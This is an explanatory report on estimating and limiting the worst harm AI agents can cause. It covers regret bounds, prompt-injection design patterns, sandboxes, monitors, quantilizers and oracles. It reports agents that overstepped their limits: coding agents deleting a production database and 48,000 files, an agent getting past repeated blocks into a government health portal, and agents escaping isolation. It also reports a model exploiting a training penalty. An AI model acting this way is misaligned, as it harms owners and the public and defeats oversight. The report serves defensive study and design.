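The definition uses two quantities. The first, ρ (the Greek letter rho), is the largest difference in value that any single decision could make if an *aligned* model, meaning one that does what its developers want, made all the later ones. Christiano assumes this to separate the effect of one decision from the effects of later mistakes. ρ includes lasting effects. If one decision let a thief switch off the refund cap, ρ would include everything the shop lost as a result, even with an aligned model in charge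 from then on.

The second quantity, k, is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. When the system makes a decision, its developers have trained it on everything that happened up to k decisions earlier, but nothing more recent.

For the refund agent without its shared cap, ρ is $200. If retraining takes six hours, k is 3,000, the number of refunds that five copies can issue in that time. This makes ρk $600,000, the same as the worst case above. Retraining usually takes longer than switching an agent off, so a shop that can switch its agent off should use the shorter delay.

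Christiano aims for the system's total value over T decisions to fall short of an aligned model's by at most O(ρk√T), meaning some constant times ρk√T. With a hundred times as many decisions, the limit on the total shortfall is only ten times as large, so the limit on the average shortfall per decision falls to a tenth. Over a long enough period, a system that meets this target does almost as well on average as if it had been aligned from the start.

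The argument uses a series of histories. In the first, the aligned model makes every decision. In the second, the system makes the first decision and the aligned model makes the rest, and so on until the system makes them all. Each history differs from the next only in who makes one decision, so the total shortfall is the sum of the shortfalls from the individual decisions. If each decision caused the maximum shortfall, the total would be ρT.

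The second part shows that learning reduces this total. After each decision, training adjusts the model by an amount that depends on a step size η. If the steps are small, the model learns slowly, which adds a loss proportional to 1/η, and if they are large, it overreacts to each example, which adds a loss proportional to ηT. If developers set η proportional to 1/√T, both losses are proportional to √T.

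This proof requires *convex* losses. A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph, plotted against the model's internal settings, never passes below the graph. The graph is then shaped like a bowl, so a model that keeps moving downhill reaches the bottom. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the proof doesn't cover them. Christiano expects something similar to hold anyway. If training can't find the best settings, the aligned model is limited too, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training could find. This is plausible but unproved, and he says he would change his mind if experiments gave evidence against it.

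The argument also depends on developers being able to score each decision accurately, although the consequences of some decisions take years to appear. And it depends on the system being unable to quickly corrupt its own retraining or take control away from people. If it could do either, one decision might cause almost any amount of harm, and ρ would be enormous.

For convex losses, the target can be tighter. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) shows that with a constant delay the best achievable shortfall grows in proportion to √(kT) instead of k√T. If the refund agent makes a million decisions and the unknown constant is 1, Christiano's expression comes to $600 million. That is more than the $200 million the agent would lose if every decision were as bad as possible, so it guarantees nothing. The textbook's version comes to about $11 million. Qiu, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Universal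 Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback*, allow delays to vary and get a shortfall of roughly √(T + D), where D is the sum of all the delays. If the shop finds most of its errors within hours, a few that take weeks to surface may add little to the total.

These results describe the long run, and the shop could go bankrupt well before then. If customers discover a new trick today, the agent will make k more decisions before feedback arrives and any retraining can take account of it. Each of those decisions could cost ρ, so the shop needs to keep ρk small. Both ρ and k depend on the deployment, so the shop can reduce ρ with a payment cap and k with a faster check, without understanding the model. A small ρk protects against sudden losses, but not against harm that builds up slowly because nobody recognises it.

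### Irreversible harm

Learning from mistakes works only if the mistakes are recoverable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that the usual guarantees permit any number of mistakes, however severe, as long as the average loss falls towards zero. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each decision. Its chance of making 1,000 decisions without a catastrophe is 37 per cent. If its risk per decision falls to 1 in 10,000 but it makes 100,000 decisions, its chance of avoiding catastrophe drops to about 0.005 per cent, even though its average performance has improved.

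Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total chance of catastrophe to approach zero, not just the average. They let the agent ask a mentor, such as a human supervisor, what to do before it acts. They prove that, in general, an agent must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. It can ask less and less often if actions that are safe in one situation are usually safe in similar ones, and if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn by standard methods. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), considers the total amount of irreversible damage as well as the chance of a single catastrophe. Both approaches depend on the agent stopping to ask. The shop can't assume that a language model will do this after an attacker has misled it, so software outside the model would have to enforce the pause.

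The shop can make some harm reversible by delaying it. If the payment software holds every refund for a few hours before sending the money, staff who discover a problem can cancel the refunds still on hold. If there is no shared cap and staff take six hours to detect a problem, a four-hour hold would limit the loss to two hours' worth of refunds, or $200,000. A hold of six hours or more would reduce the loss to nothing, but honest customers would have to wait longer for their money.

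Once the customer list has left the shop, however, nobody can recall it, so finding out after one minute is hardly better than finding out after six hours. The shop may never find out at all, since Anthropic notes that when an attacker has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. In Christiano's terms, one decision can do all the damage, so shortening k doesn't help and the shop has to reduce ρ instead.

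Nagaraj and Lee prove a version of this. In their model, only prevention can satisfy a limit on irreversible harm, no matter how much detection or recovery is added. The result partly follows from their assumption that reviewers can't intercept an irreversible action, though a person who reads an email before it goes out can stop it. Such review is still weaker than making the harmful action impossible, because an attacker can keep trying until a reviewer misses something. To protect the customer list, the shop would do better to let the agent open only the record of the customer it is dealing with and email only that customer.

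### Choosing a tolerable loss

A business can tolerate, at most, a loss it would survive. Knight Capital's 45 minutes of bad trades pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Banks find their limit through *reverse stress testing*, in which they start from their own failure and work backwards to the events that could cause it. Nagaraj and Lee recommend this method for cases where nobody can list the dangerous scenarios in advance. A shop with $300,000 in reserve would start from the loss of that sum and see that a $600,000 worst case is unacceptable.

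The tolerable loss should be well below the point of ruin, partly because the worst case can happen more than once. If the shop restarts its agent after each $10,000 theft and suffers four before it finds the cause, it loses $40,000.

Anthropic argues that as agents become able to do the work of a person or a whole team, not using them means giving up larger benefits, which can justify accepting more risk. That is reasonable for losses the shop would bear and could recover from. It is less convincing for leaked addresses, because the shop keeps the savings while its customers suffer the harm.

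So the shop needs a separate limit for each kind of harm. Nagaraj and Lee suggest that the finance department set the limit on money, the head of security set the limit on data, and the board or a regulator set any limits that nobody may trade away. In a small shop, one person may set them all, but that person should still write each limit down separately before seeing what the agent would save.

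How the shop words a limit can also decide whether a design passes. A limit on the loss exceeded in one session in a hundred doesn't restrict how large the losses in those sessions can be. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation with no safeguards, one session in a hundred lost more than about $17,000, and those sessions lost about $166,000 on average. As they added safeguards, the once-in-a-hundred figure fell below their $2,500 limit, so a shop that checked only that figure would have approved the design. The average loss in the worst one percent of sessions never fell below the limit, because a single irreversible transfer typically cost about $80,000.

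If no redesign can bring the worst case within the limit and keep the agent useful, the remaining option is not to deploy it, at least for now. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its Claude Mythos Preview model because it judged the possible damage too great. It expected to release similarly capable models more widely once safeguards had matured and defenders had strengthened critical systems.

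## Which designs keep the worst output small, and do they hold?

A shop can try a different design before giving up on an agent. The refund cap works because all the money passes through one piece of software that can count it. An agent that reads strangers' emails and writes replies has no such obvious place for a limit, so researchers have looked for ways to stop text that an attacker could have written from triggering the actions an attacker wants. Some safeguards that predate AI agents, such as narrow permissions and automatic takeovers, also suit many of them.

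### Six patterns for agents that read untrusted text

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can meet this rule, so each of their six patterns restricts what the agent can do.

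The strictest design is the *action selector*. The model responds to a request by picking an action from a fixed list, and it never sees the result. A customer service chatbot, for example, might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the password settings. An attacker who fully controls the model can make it pick the wrong action, or the same action a thousand times, but can't add to the list. The worst case is the most harmful action on the list. If an action has blanks for the model to fill in, the designer has to assume the worst value for each blank, so "refund order number __" is safer than "refund __ dollars to __".

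An assistant that works with a calendar or an inbox needs more freedom. In *plan-then-execute*, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data, and ordinary software blocks any call not on the list. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The model plans to read the calendar and then send an email to John Doe's address. An attacker who hides instructions in a calendar invitation can't add a step or change the recipient, but can still rewrite the whole email. The boss might then receive a request to approve a payment, apparently from an employee he trusts.

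Fixing the recipient stops the schedule from going to a stranger, but the email can still cause harm through the boss, so the worst case depends on what he would do in response to it. The plan also has to restrict more than which tools the assistant uses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an assistant limited to finding and moving files could still find sensitive ones and move them to a public network drive.

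*Map-reduce* suits jobs with many documents. A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, and a second step combines the answers. If the job is to send this month's invoices to the accounts department, each copy answers yes or no to whether its file is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't affect the other files, and its author could have achieved the same result with a fake invoice. If the model misjudges every file, accounts might receive every document in the folder, so a business worried about this should check what else the folder contains.

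In the *dual model* pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, one model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. For example, the quarantined model might find an email address in a document and store it under a label. The first model can then use that label to send an email, and the software fills in the address without showing it to the model. A compromised quarantined model can't send anything, but it can store the attacker's address instead of the right one. If its job is to draft a reply, it can hide in the draft any confidential information it was working from.

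A model can also write its whole plan as a computer program, a design Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call *code-then-execute*. For the email to the boss, the program reads the calendar, has a quarantined model tidy the text, and sends the result to John Doe. As before, an attacker can change the text but not the recipient. A program can handle more complicated jobs than a list of steps, and other software can inspect it before it runs.

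These five patterns mainly guard against text in documents and tool results. *Context minimisation* guards against a dishonest user. For example, someone might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and slip in an instruction to offer a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query, deletes the user's message, and only then lets the model write a reply from the results. The message can't influence the wording of the reply, but the user can still use it to influence the query. If a chatbot answers questions from medicine leaflets, a user could steer the search away from the passage on who shouldn't take the drug.

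Most of these limits hold against planted text, but worst-case output analysis assumes that the model might output anything. A malicious user or a fault in the planning model could therefore produce a harmful plan. Plan-then-execute, code-then-execute and the dual model would then allow everything the planner's tools allow. The action selector keeps its limit, and so does map-reduce if ordinary software combines the answers. Under context minimisation, a compromised model can still run any query the database accepts and tell the customer anything. The shop should therefore work out one figure for planted text and another for a compromised planner, and base the second entirely on the limits in the tools.

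In the paper's customer service example, a customer might persuade a furniture shop's chatbot to return somebody else's order. Whichever pattern the shop uses, it still has to restrict each session to the logged-in customer's records.

### Safeguards for any agent

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) traces the main principles to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. *Least privilege* means giving each part of a system only the permissions its task requires. *Complete mediation* means checking every attempt to use a resource, not just the first.

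*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, applies these principles to agents. It treats the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program, with a *reference monitor* between the model and everything it could damage. The monitor checks each requested action against a written policy and permits or refuses it. The paper examines eleven real attacks on AI products. In all eleven, information flowed somewhere it should not have, and in at least six the agent had more access than it needed. The researchers chose these attacks as illustrations and argued afterwards that the principles could have prevented them, so the counts suggest where to look for weaknesses but don't measure how many attacks a good design stops.

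Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a phone app. An app does a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions once, but a general-purpose agent's job changes with each request. A second model could choose the permissions for each task, but it might be fooled by the same tricks as the agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats reliably translating a request in everyday language into a precise policy as an unsolved research problem. The shop can mostly avoid this problem by giving its agent one narrow job.

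Permissions can also expire. Zhang and colleagues propose creating a temporary agent for each task, giving it only the data it needs, and discarding it at the end. A planted instruction then disappears with the agent, even if nobody noticed it. A component that learns from experience decides how much data the agent gets. It could choose badly, so only the design's fixed, rule-based firewall counts in a worst-case calculation.

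A *sandbox* restricts the files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also suggest replacing powerful general commands with narrower ones, such as a tool that can only search. A sandbox does little to prevent harm the agent can do with what is inside it. For example, an agent that analyses a company's salary records in a perfectly sealed environment can still reveal them in the chart it was asked to draw.

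A cap on the number of actions limits the total damage only if the damage from each action is also limited. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. No person could have stepped in fast enough, but a cap of ten deletions a minute would have held the loss to about 20 files in that time. The same cap would be useless if a single deletion could remove a whole database.

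A delay gives staff time to cancel a payment, but undoing a deletion also requires a copy that the agent can't reach. In *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, Tom's Hardware describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season, leaving the show unable to air. A tested backup that the agent had no permission to alter would probably have limited the damage to a delay of days.

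Human approval has weaknesses besides tired reviewers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that even an alert reviewer can miss data hidden in characters that don't appear on screen. Checking an email by voice through a smartwatch is even harder. Approval also covers only the actions that trigger a request. The coding agent Claude Code asked for permission before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack that used one such command, which Claude Code's developers had mistakenly exempted.

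### A simple controller behind a complex one

Refusing an action is enough when doing nothing is safe. An aircraft in flight can't safely do nothing, so control engineers developed *runtime assurance*, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a complex one is about to do something dangerous. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the idea in 2001. One of his examples was the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new flight controller and a second one based on the 747's well-understood control laws.

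The arrangement combines a complex controller, a simple controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers have to verify the simple controller and the monitor, but the complex controller can be a neural network that nobody understands. The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe.

Suppose a neural network drives a warehouse robot, and the simple controller can only brake. Every τ seconds, the monitor measures the robot's speed v and its distance d from the nearest stationary obstacle. The worst thing the network could do before the next check is accelerate straight at the obstacle. If a is the robot's greatest acceleration and b is its braking power, the network can keep control for another interval only if

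d > vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² / 2b

The first two terms are the distance the robot covers before the next check, and the third is the distance it then needs to stop. At 2 metres per second, with a = 1, b = 2 and ten checks a second, the total is about 1.3 metres. With one check a second, it is 4.75 metres. The robot will stop in time whatever the network outputs. The time between checks, τ, plays the role of the detection delay, and no person has to watch.

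The guarantee depends on the numbers in the formula being accurate. If a wet floor makes the brakes half as effective, a robot that the monitor had classified as barely safe could hit the obstacle at about 1.5 metres per second, and a monitor that doesn't measure grip would give no warning.

A shop could build something similar for refunds. When the agent has paid out $4,000 of its $5,000 daily allowance, an ordinary web form could take over, pay the refunds that match the warehouse's records, and queue the rest for staff. Customers would still get some service, and the shop would still have $1,000 in reserve. But a takeover works only if the problem can be caught while it is still recoverable. A leak of the customer list can't be caught in time, so the shop still has to prevent it outright.

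The safeguards differ in how much they rely on people:

| Safeguard | Does it hold whatever the model outputs? | Does someone have to notice a problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions, sandbox | Yes, if nothing bypasses the check | No |
| Cap on total loss | Yes | No |
| Cap on loss per hour | Yes | Yes, because the loss grows until someone stops the agent |
| Delay or undo | Yes, if the agent can't cancel it | Yes, before time runs out |
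| Human approval | Only if the agent can't approve or skip its own requests | Yes, every time |
| Runtime assurance | Yes, within the conditions engineers planned for | No, but the monitor has to measure the danger |

### How well the limits hold in an experiment

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a combination of these safeguards on an agent that could run commands and change files on a Windows computer. The design borrows a rule from accounting that nobody should both propose and approve a payment. One component drafts an action, a gate outside the model decides whether to allow it, an executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log. When the gate refers an action to a person, no reply counts as a refusal. An approval works once, and only for the exact file that the gate examined.

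Jing assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, and wrote 313 test cases before evaluating any version of the system. The cases included 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations and 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous operation. The rest tampered with approvals or broke parts of the system to see whether it would fail safely. Five of the disguised operations could never have run, so the attack success rates cover the other 117.

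| Configuration | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full approval system | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full approval system and sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

These figures make the suitably pessimistic assumption that a person grants every request for approval. The last step, from 30.8 to 7.7 per cent, came entirely from the sandbox, an ordinary feature of the operating environment, and Jing warns against crediting the approval system with it. The sandbox also caused all the wrongful refusals. The first count was 11 of the 54 ordinary tasks, but in five of them Jing's model of the sandbox had wrongly counted reading a file as changing it. The other six failed because the sandbox blocked work in a folder where the gate allowed it.

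The 7.7 per cent is a prediction from that model of the sandbox. Jing then ran 94 of the disguised attacks against a copy of the real system. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five took effect, or 7.6 per cent. The rates are close, but none of the five attacks that worked was among those the model had predicted would work. In three of them, the agent deleted files inside its own workspace, where it had permission to. One result was unclear. The fifth was a real escape, in which the agent deleted a decoy file that the sandbox should have protected. The sandbox blocked changes to outside files on every disk but blocked deletions on only one, whereas Jing's model treated changes and deletions alike.

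A more direct test ran the same attacks with the sandbox on and off. In 88 valid pairs, 45 attacks succeeded only with the sandbox off, and none succeeded only with it on. This is good evidence that the sandbox stops some attacks, though the test covered only one computer with one operating system.

For a worst-case analysis, though, 7.7 per cent is high, because it means that nine of the 117 attacks worked and an attacker needs only one. Jing also fixed the attacks in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how many an opponent would find by adapting to the defences. The deployed version had a separate "false allow" rate of 23 per cent, apparently for the 74 openly dangerous operations, again assuming that a person approves every request. The owner still has to ask how much damage the successful attacks could do.

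Instructions alone did much worse. Jing told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action and ran each of them on 150 cases five times. Jing counted 94.7 per cent of the disguised attacks as successful and concluded that "a prompt is a request, not an enforcement mechanism". In that count, a model that asked for approval, as instructed, scored the same as one that went ahead, so the figure would be lower with an attentive person answering the requests. The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times in only 49 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

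The benchmark also exposed four defects that design review had missed. The gate at first approved a description of an action without checking the file that would carry it out, and two of seven live attempts to exploit this deleted a decoy file. Approvals could be used more than once. The log lost up to 31 per cent of its entries when eight processes wrote to it at once. A programming error also made the system refuse certain requests every time, which looked like strict security. Jing fixed all four, but an owner who had calculated a worst case from the original design documents would have relied on an approval check that didn't work.

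### Three incidents

Real incidents allow a different test of the method. For each incident, we can ask what the agent had the authority to do, what worst case its owner would have calculated beforehand, and whether the actual harm exceeded that figure.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single request to the hosting company, Railway, deleted the database and the backups stored with it. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Some finer details come from the agent's own account, which The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises treating with caution.

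The agent was doing a routine job in a test copy of the system when it found an access key in an unrelated file. According to a summary on bubbles.town, someone had created the key for managing web addresses, but it could also delete live data. An owner who didn't know about the key would reasonably have expected, at worst, to lose the test copy and spend a few hours rebuilding it. An owner who knew about the key but believed its stated purpose would have added some broken web addresses to that estimate, and would still have greatly underestimated the possible damage.

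More vigilant staff could not have prevented this, because a single request did all the damage. A confirmation message would have helped only if it had gone to a person by a route the agent couldn't use. A key that worked only for web addresses would have stopped the deletion. Backups under a separate login would have made it reversible, and something similar eventually saved the company. Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that PocketOS first had to use a three-month-old copy, and that Railway later restored the lost data from disaster backups kept elsewhere. PocketOS could have counted those backups in its worst-case estimate only if it had known about them and had reason to think they would work.

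The deletion of the 48,000 files may have involved a similar mistake about where a boundary lay. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which make a folder stored in one place appear inside another. An owner who gives an agent one folder and counts only the files stored there will underestimate how many the agent could delete if the folder contains junctions and the software follows them.

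The breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 is harder to analyse because the agent had no account there. The AI Incident Database describes an OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicines, was repeatedly blocked, and reportedly got past the blocks into non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises and says this happened during internal training and evaluation. According to OpenAI, the model reached aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that it also wrote files to a server, which investigators were still examining when Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) appeared. Neither OpenAI nor the government had found evidence that it saw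 any patient's records.

Under the NCSC's open-door rule, this agent's worst case was whatever a hostile person could have done with the same internet connection, including attacking any website it reached. Someone who thought of the agent as a reader of public web pages would have expected, at worst, an inaccurate report and some wasted computing time. The worst case under the rule depended on how well thousands of strangers had secured their own systems, so OpenAI couldn't quantify it without limiting the connection itself, for example to saved copies of web pages, or to a service that fetches pages from approved sites and can't send anything else.

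A calculation that relied on quick detection would have failed too. Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that OpenAI discovered the June breaches in August and told the Australian authorities in September, through a general email address. Even if OpenAI took only a month to discover them, an owner who had assumed a six-hour delay would have underestimated it by a factor of more than 100. The agent ran into several refusals, so software set to halt it after the first few might have done so within minutes.

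### Checking the boundary

In all these cases, the owner could have correctly calculated the most damage an agent could do inside a test system, a folder or a set of public web pages, and still have underestimated the worst outcome. Such an estimate holds only if the agent can't get out, and owners tend to describe the boundary they intended to build rather than the one that exists.

In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during internal training and evaluation and also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Some critics conclude that no boundary will contain a capable enough agent, because it will find weaknesses the designers missed, and they can cite this attack as evidence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the containment was incomplete, because the designers had restricted the agents' direct connections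 but not everything the agents could do through a shared service. The case therefore shows a failure to apply the principles rather than a flaw in them.

That reply is fair in this particular case but too convenient as a general defence, because almost any escape looks like incomplete containment afterwards. The same paper argues more convincingly that people can inspect a written policy and tighten it step by step. If the enforcement works and the policy's terms keep their meaning, removing a permission never opens a new gap. Retraining a model doesn't give that assurance, because fixing one behaviour may worsen another. The paper also recommends small, single-purpose trusted components, since a large shared service gives an agent more to exploit.

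The shop can test the rest of its boundary as it tested the refund cap, by trying to cause the damage on a copy of the system. The copy has to be properly separate from the live system. When Jing ran attacks with the sandbox switched off, two of them reached the live system and deleted a protected file, which Jing then restored. A simpler first step is for an engineer at the shop to search every file the agent can read for passwords and access keys, and to find out from each key's issuer everything the key permits. At PocketOS, that search could have found the key used to delete the database.

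## What if the output is advice, code or research that people act on?

A chatbot's owner can't make its advice less dangerous by removing its permissions, because the person who follows the advice already has the power to act. Even a chatbot with no tools, passwords or records can tell a patient to stop taking a heart drug, and the patient can do so without going through any software. A shop, by contrast, can cap refunds because its agent has to issue them through the payment software.

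Code has the same problem. An agent may write a program inside a sealed sandbox, but once installed, the program runs with whatever permissions an engineer gives it. If an agent updates the shop's payment software, the worst case includes everything the software can do. The agent could remove the refund cap, so the shop can't count the cap as an external safeguard until someone independent of the agent has checked the new version.

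The effects of a research paper can spread further. Suppose a model analyses a drug trial and reports a benefit that doesn't exist. Doctors may change their prescriptions, other researchers may build on the result, and a committee may write it into a guideline. Retracting the paper years later would not undo the treatment that patients had received.

The shop could calculate its worst-case loss from refunds because it knew how many payments could go out and how much each could cost. This is harder with text, because the model could write anything and the damage depends on who reads it, whether they believe it and what they do next. It is also hard to estimate how long harm would go undetected, since a patient who gets worse may never connect the decline with the advice.

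A careful reader offers some protection, but people often ask a model for help because they can't do the work themselves, and then they may not be able to check the model's output either.

### Choosing from a checked list

One way to bound advice is to restrict the possible answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) study an *oracle*, an AI system that can only answer questions. They assume that it is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape human control, and that at least one possible answer would persuade someone to release it. Their *low-bandwidth oracle* can only pick from a list of answers that people have already judged safe. It resembles the action selector, except that a person carries out the chosen action.

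A doctor could list four treatments she would be willing to give a patient and let the model choose one. The worst case is then the worst of the four, however the model chooses. She has to write a separate list for each patient, because penicillin is safe for most people but can kill someone who is allergic to it. The model also can't suggest a treatment she hasn't thought of, and she may have consulted it to find one.

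Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the method to research funding. The oracle picks a project from a list, and the funder pays for that project and another chosen at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice did. If every project on the list is harmless, the funder can lose only the money. But the method can't produce the research itself, because the list of possible answers doubles with each extra bit of information. A ten-bit answer has 1,024 possibilities, and a hundred-bit answer has more than 10³⁰. A hundred bits is only about a dozen characters of ordinary text, far shorter than a useful program.

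Splitting a long answer into short, safe messages doesn't make the whole answer safe. Suppose people are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations, and two safe halves could form a dangerous answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore allow splitting only if people can verify and reward the first half before asking for the second. Similarly, if a doctor asks for a painkiller on Monday and a blood thinner on Friday, each recommendation may be safe alone, but some pairs cause dangerous bleeding.

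The check also has to cover how people will react to an answer. If a newspaper asks an oracle which of ten banks is most likely to fail, the answer is just a name, but publishing it could start a run on that bank. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider such questions the worst ones to ask, because the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it.

Their other design, the *counterfactual oracle*, can give answers of any length. Occasionally a random event hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later compares it with what happened. The oracle is rewarded only for these hidden answers, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. This removes a motive for harmful answers but does not make them impossible, so in a worst-case analysis it counts as weaker protection than a checked list.

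### Staying close to what trusted people would do

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method that doesn't require checking each answer. It starts from a *trusted distribution*, such as the answers experienced doctors would give to a question, weighted by how often they would give each one. A *quantilizer* ranks these answers by some score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random according to the weights. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between a human and a system that always takes the highest-scoring action. The quantilizer will seldom choose an odd answer that scores well for a bad reason, because doctors seldom give it.

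Let P(a) be the chance that a trusted doctor gives answer a, and Q(a) the chance that the quantilizer does. The answers it keeps have a total weight of q, so scaling them up to a total of 1 multiplies each chance by 1/q. It never picks the others. Therefore:

Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q

If c(a) is the harm answer a does, and is never negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all answers gives:

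quantilizer's expected harm ≤ (trusted doctors' expected harm)/q

For q = 0.01, the multiplier is 100. If the doctors' answers do an average of $2 of harm, the quantilizer's do at most $200, however badly someone designed the score. It reaches this limit only if all the harmful answers fall in the top 1 per cent. The same calculation applies to the chance of a dangerous answer:

| Trusted doctors' chance of a dangerous answer | Highest possible chance for the quantilizer, q = 0.01 |
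|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100 or more | No useful limit |

This bounds the expected loss, not the worst-case loss. If doctors would give a fatal answer once in a billion consultations, the quantilizer might give it once in ten million. Across ten million independent consultations, the chance of at least one such answer would be about 63 per cent. The multiplier can also grow over several steps. If a system quantilizes three successive choices separately, it could make a harmful sequence up to 100³, or a million, times more likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but still assumes a limit on the expected loss from the trusted behaviour.

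The doctors' answers may be worse than the owner thinks, and the owner usually has only a model trained to imitate them. Suppose no doctor would ever prescribe a certain drug to patients with a rare condition. A quantilizer built on the doctors' real answers would never prescribe it either. But an imitation trained on no such cases has no basis for ruling the drug out, and might give it a chance of 1 in 1,000. A quantilizer built on that imitation could prescribe the drug to 1 in 10 of these patients.

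In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) analyse this gap in a related method, where developers train a language model to earn rewards but penalise it for straying from an imitation of human behaviour. They prove that, for an idealised imitator, a simple event with no precedent in the training data can leave the model free to pursue nearly the maximum reward with little penalty, even by behaving in ways the humans never would. More data helps only extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring. When they trained a real language model this way, it exploited the same weakness, and they called the result "not catastrophic, but it is bad". They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, but nobody yet has a practical version to test.

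The bound can also fail when answers may do great good as well as great harm. If the trusted group's work turns out well on average only because a few enormous benefits outweigh a few disasters, a quantilizer might keep the disasters and lose the benefits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that if the unseen effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation of the trusted group has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* argues that fully general, autonomous tasks fit this description because their consequences can reach very far. Much research also fits it.

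Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a misleading score. They achieved the intended goal better than systems that maximised the score. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation in only one task, which involved a hopping robot, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. If imitation is good enough for a medical chatbot, its owner has little reason to risk multiplying the expected harm by 100.

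### Measuring the harm an answer adds

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating the harm each answer would do before releasing it. The predictor estimates how likely statements are to be true. The paper calls it disinterested because developers would never reward it in training for the effects of its predictions. Before releasing a prediction, separate software uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if the prediction is released and if it is withheld.

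The software compares the two chances on a scale called *log-odds*. If p₁ is the chance of harm after release and p₀ the chance after silence, then:

added harm = ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))

To calculate added harm, the software divides the chance of serious harm if the chatbot answers by the chance if it says nothing, then takes the natural log. A negative result counts as zero, and the software withholds the answer if the result reaches a set threshold. If a patient has a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm when the chatbot says nothing and a 3 in 10,000 chance when it answers, the added harm is ln 3, or about 1.1. Because the software compares answering with silence, it doesn't block advice to cancer patients just because many of them will die anyway.

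An increase from 10 to 25 per cent also scores 1.1, but it means 15 more victims in every 100 patients rather than two more in every 10,000. An owner who wants to limit the number of victims would therefore need different thresholds for different questions, or an additional limit on the absolute increase.

Unlike limits on the model's permissions, this method can account for what people do after reading an answer. But the estimate comes from the predictor itself, so it is not an external safeguard. If the predictor doesn't predict a harm, the software will let the answer through.

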